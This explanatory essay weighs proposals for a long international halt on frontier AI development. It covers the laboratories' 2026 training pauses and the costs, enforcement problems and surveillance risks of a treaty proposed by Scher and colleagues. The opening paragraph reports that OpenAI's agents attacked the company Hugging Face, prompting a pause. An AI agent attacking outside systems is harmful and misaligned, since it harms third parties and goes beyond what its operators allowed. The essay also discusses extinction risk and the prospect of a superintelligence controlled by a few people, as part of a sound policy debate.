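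The laboratories themselves have come closest to a real halt. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run of that kind and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

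These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it is worried enough, even with rivals close behind. But they fall well short of the four conditions. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and neither pause applied to anyone else. The pauses also had a different aim, which was to give the companies time to improve their security before carrying on. They delayed more capable AI without limiting how capable it could become.

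### Cost, enforcement and concentration of power

A decades-long halt would be very expensive. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would deprive people of useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and end America's lead in AI. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. They would also allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

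That reply depends on the 10% figure. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so most gave a lower chance. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a thousand and expects AI to cure diseases could reasonably think the treaty would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Scher and colleagues answer that a long halt can end early if the danger turns out to be smaller than they fear, but nobody could undo an extinction.

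Limits on AI development may be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four now have nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence can survive a few more nuclear states, but by Scher and colleagues' reasoning, even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. However, frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, and inspectors could look for power use and talk to whistleblowers. Coalition governments could also keep track of the people with the skills for the restricted research, since there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

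Hidden projects would still be possible, particularly if software kept improving. A government could also leave the treaty openly and start training on chips it already had. Destroying the chips would give everyone else more warning, perhaps ten years, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep them so people could keep using today's AI. Their last resort, disrupting another country's data centres, could start a war.

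Tracking chips, training runs and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards.

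The comparison is fair if such a superintelligence is likely and the treaty would prevent it. People who doubt either would be accepting new surveillance for protection from something that might never happen. Oversight by several countries would also be more limited than it sounds. The treaty's governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the coalition.
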